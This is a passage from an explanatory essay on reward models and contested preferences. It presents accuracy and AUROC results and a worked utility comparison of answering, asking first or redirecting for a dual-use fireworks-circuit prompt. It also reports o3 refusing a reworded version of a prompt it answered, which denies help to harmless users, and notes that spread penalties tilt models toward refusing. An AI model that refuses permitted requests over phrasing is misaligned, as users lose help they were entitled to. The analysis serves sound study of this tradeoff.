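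| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

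The new mean-and-variance model identified contested pairs better than the single-score models, without losing accuracy. The earlier method ignored ties and the strength of preferences, and its weaker results suggest these details are worth recording. However, the two methods also differ in other ways.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still low for practical use. Suppose 11% of pairs are strongly contested, as in MultiPref, and the model's scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width. Flagging the 10% of pairs scored as most contested would then catch only about 18% of the strongly contested pairs, and about four in five flagged pairs would not be strongly contested.

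A better detector would stop developers from mistaking a divided population for a united one, but it wouldn't show whether the division came from opposed groups, incomparability or confusion. Developers would also have to decide how to respond to the division. If opinions vary more about the circuit than about the refusal, subtracting a penalty for spread favours refusing. Such a penalty gives extra weight to the people who dislike the circuit most, so using it is another choice between values.

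### Removing contested prompts

Zhang and colleagues suggest using these predictions to remove divisive prompts from general benchmarks, because an AI judge that always favours responses that answer the prompt will penalise a model for following a different but reasonable policy. They found the divisive prompts in WildBench by averaging the predictions for the responses of five leading models.

Removing contested prompts makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure abilities such as writing or coding. A model shouldn't appear worse at these because it declined to describe a stranger's photograph. But developers also use benchmark rankings to choose between models, and removing these prompts hides some of the most important differences between them. A model that refuses every dual-use request and one that answers them all could receive the same score.

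The disputed prompts could instead go into a separate section that reports how often each model refuses, asks for clarification or answers, without naming a winner. Users could then decide which behaviour they want. A developer would still have to choose one behaviour for training.

### Comparing policies across all users

Since a chatbot usually can't tell who is asking, annotators could compare policies instead of single responses. For the fireworks prompt, they would judge which policy works best for the whole mix of hobbyists, students and attackers.

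Suppose 10,000 people send the prompt and ten of them are attackers. A full answer is worth 1 to each harmless user, and a redirection is worth 0.4. If the model first replies with a question about the user's purpose, each harmless user loses 0.1, and 10% of them leave without answering. Half of the attackers lie well enough to get the circuit. Each attacker who gets it causes harm h, measured in the same units, and would otherwise have caused none.

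The total values are:

- **Answer everyone:** 9,990 − 10h
- **Ask, then answer if the purpose seems legitimate:** (0.9 − 0.1) × 9,990 − 5h = 7,992 − 5h
- **Redirect everyone:** 0.4 × 9,990 = 3,996

| Policy | h = 200 | h = 600 | h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | **7,990** | 3,990 | −10 |
| Ask first | 6,992 | **4,992** | 2,992 |
| Redirect everyone | 3,996 | 3,996 | **3,996** |

Answering is best when h is below about 400, asking when it is between about 400 and 800, and redirecting when it is higher. A vote among the people who sent the prompt would favour an immediate answer in every column, because 9,990 of them have nothing to gain from the other policies. The value of asking also depends on the later turns, so annotators would have to judge more than the first response.

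This approach helps most when a comparison seems unclear because facts are missing. Developers can estimate how many users abandon a conversation after a question, and might test how easily people can invent a convincing purpose. These facts can change the result. If seven of the ten attackers lied successfully instead of five, asking would not be the best policy for any value of h.

It can also help when no exact exchange rate between harm and benefit exists. Suppose any value of h from 450 to 700 is reasonable. Answering is better than redirecting at 450 but worse at 700, so neither is better across the whole range. Asking is better than both at every value in the range, so the developer no longer needs to rank answering against redirecting, though that comparison remains unresolved. If the reasonable range were 200 to 1,000, each policy would be best for some values of h, and the developer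 would still have to choose.

Comparing policies can also reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in a single pair. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 a second version of the fireworks prompt that requested the same information but began by asking how to light the charge "at a distance". o3 answered the first version but refused the second. An annotator who saw only one version might approve of o3's response. As a policy, however, this behaviour mainly stops attackers who don't think to reword their request, and it denies help to some harmless users because of their phrasing.

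None of these studies asked annotators to compare policies in this way. Doing so would be harder than choosing between two responses, because they would need to consider users they can't see and rare harms.
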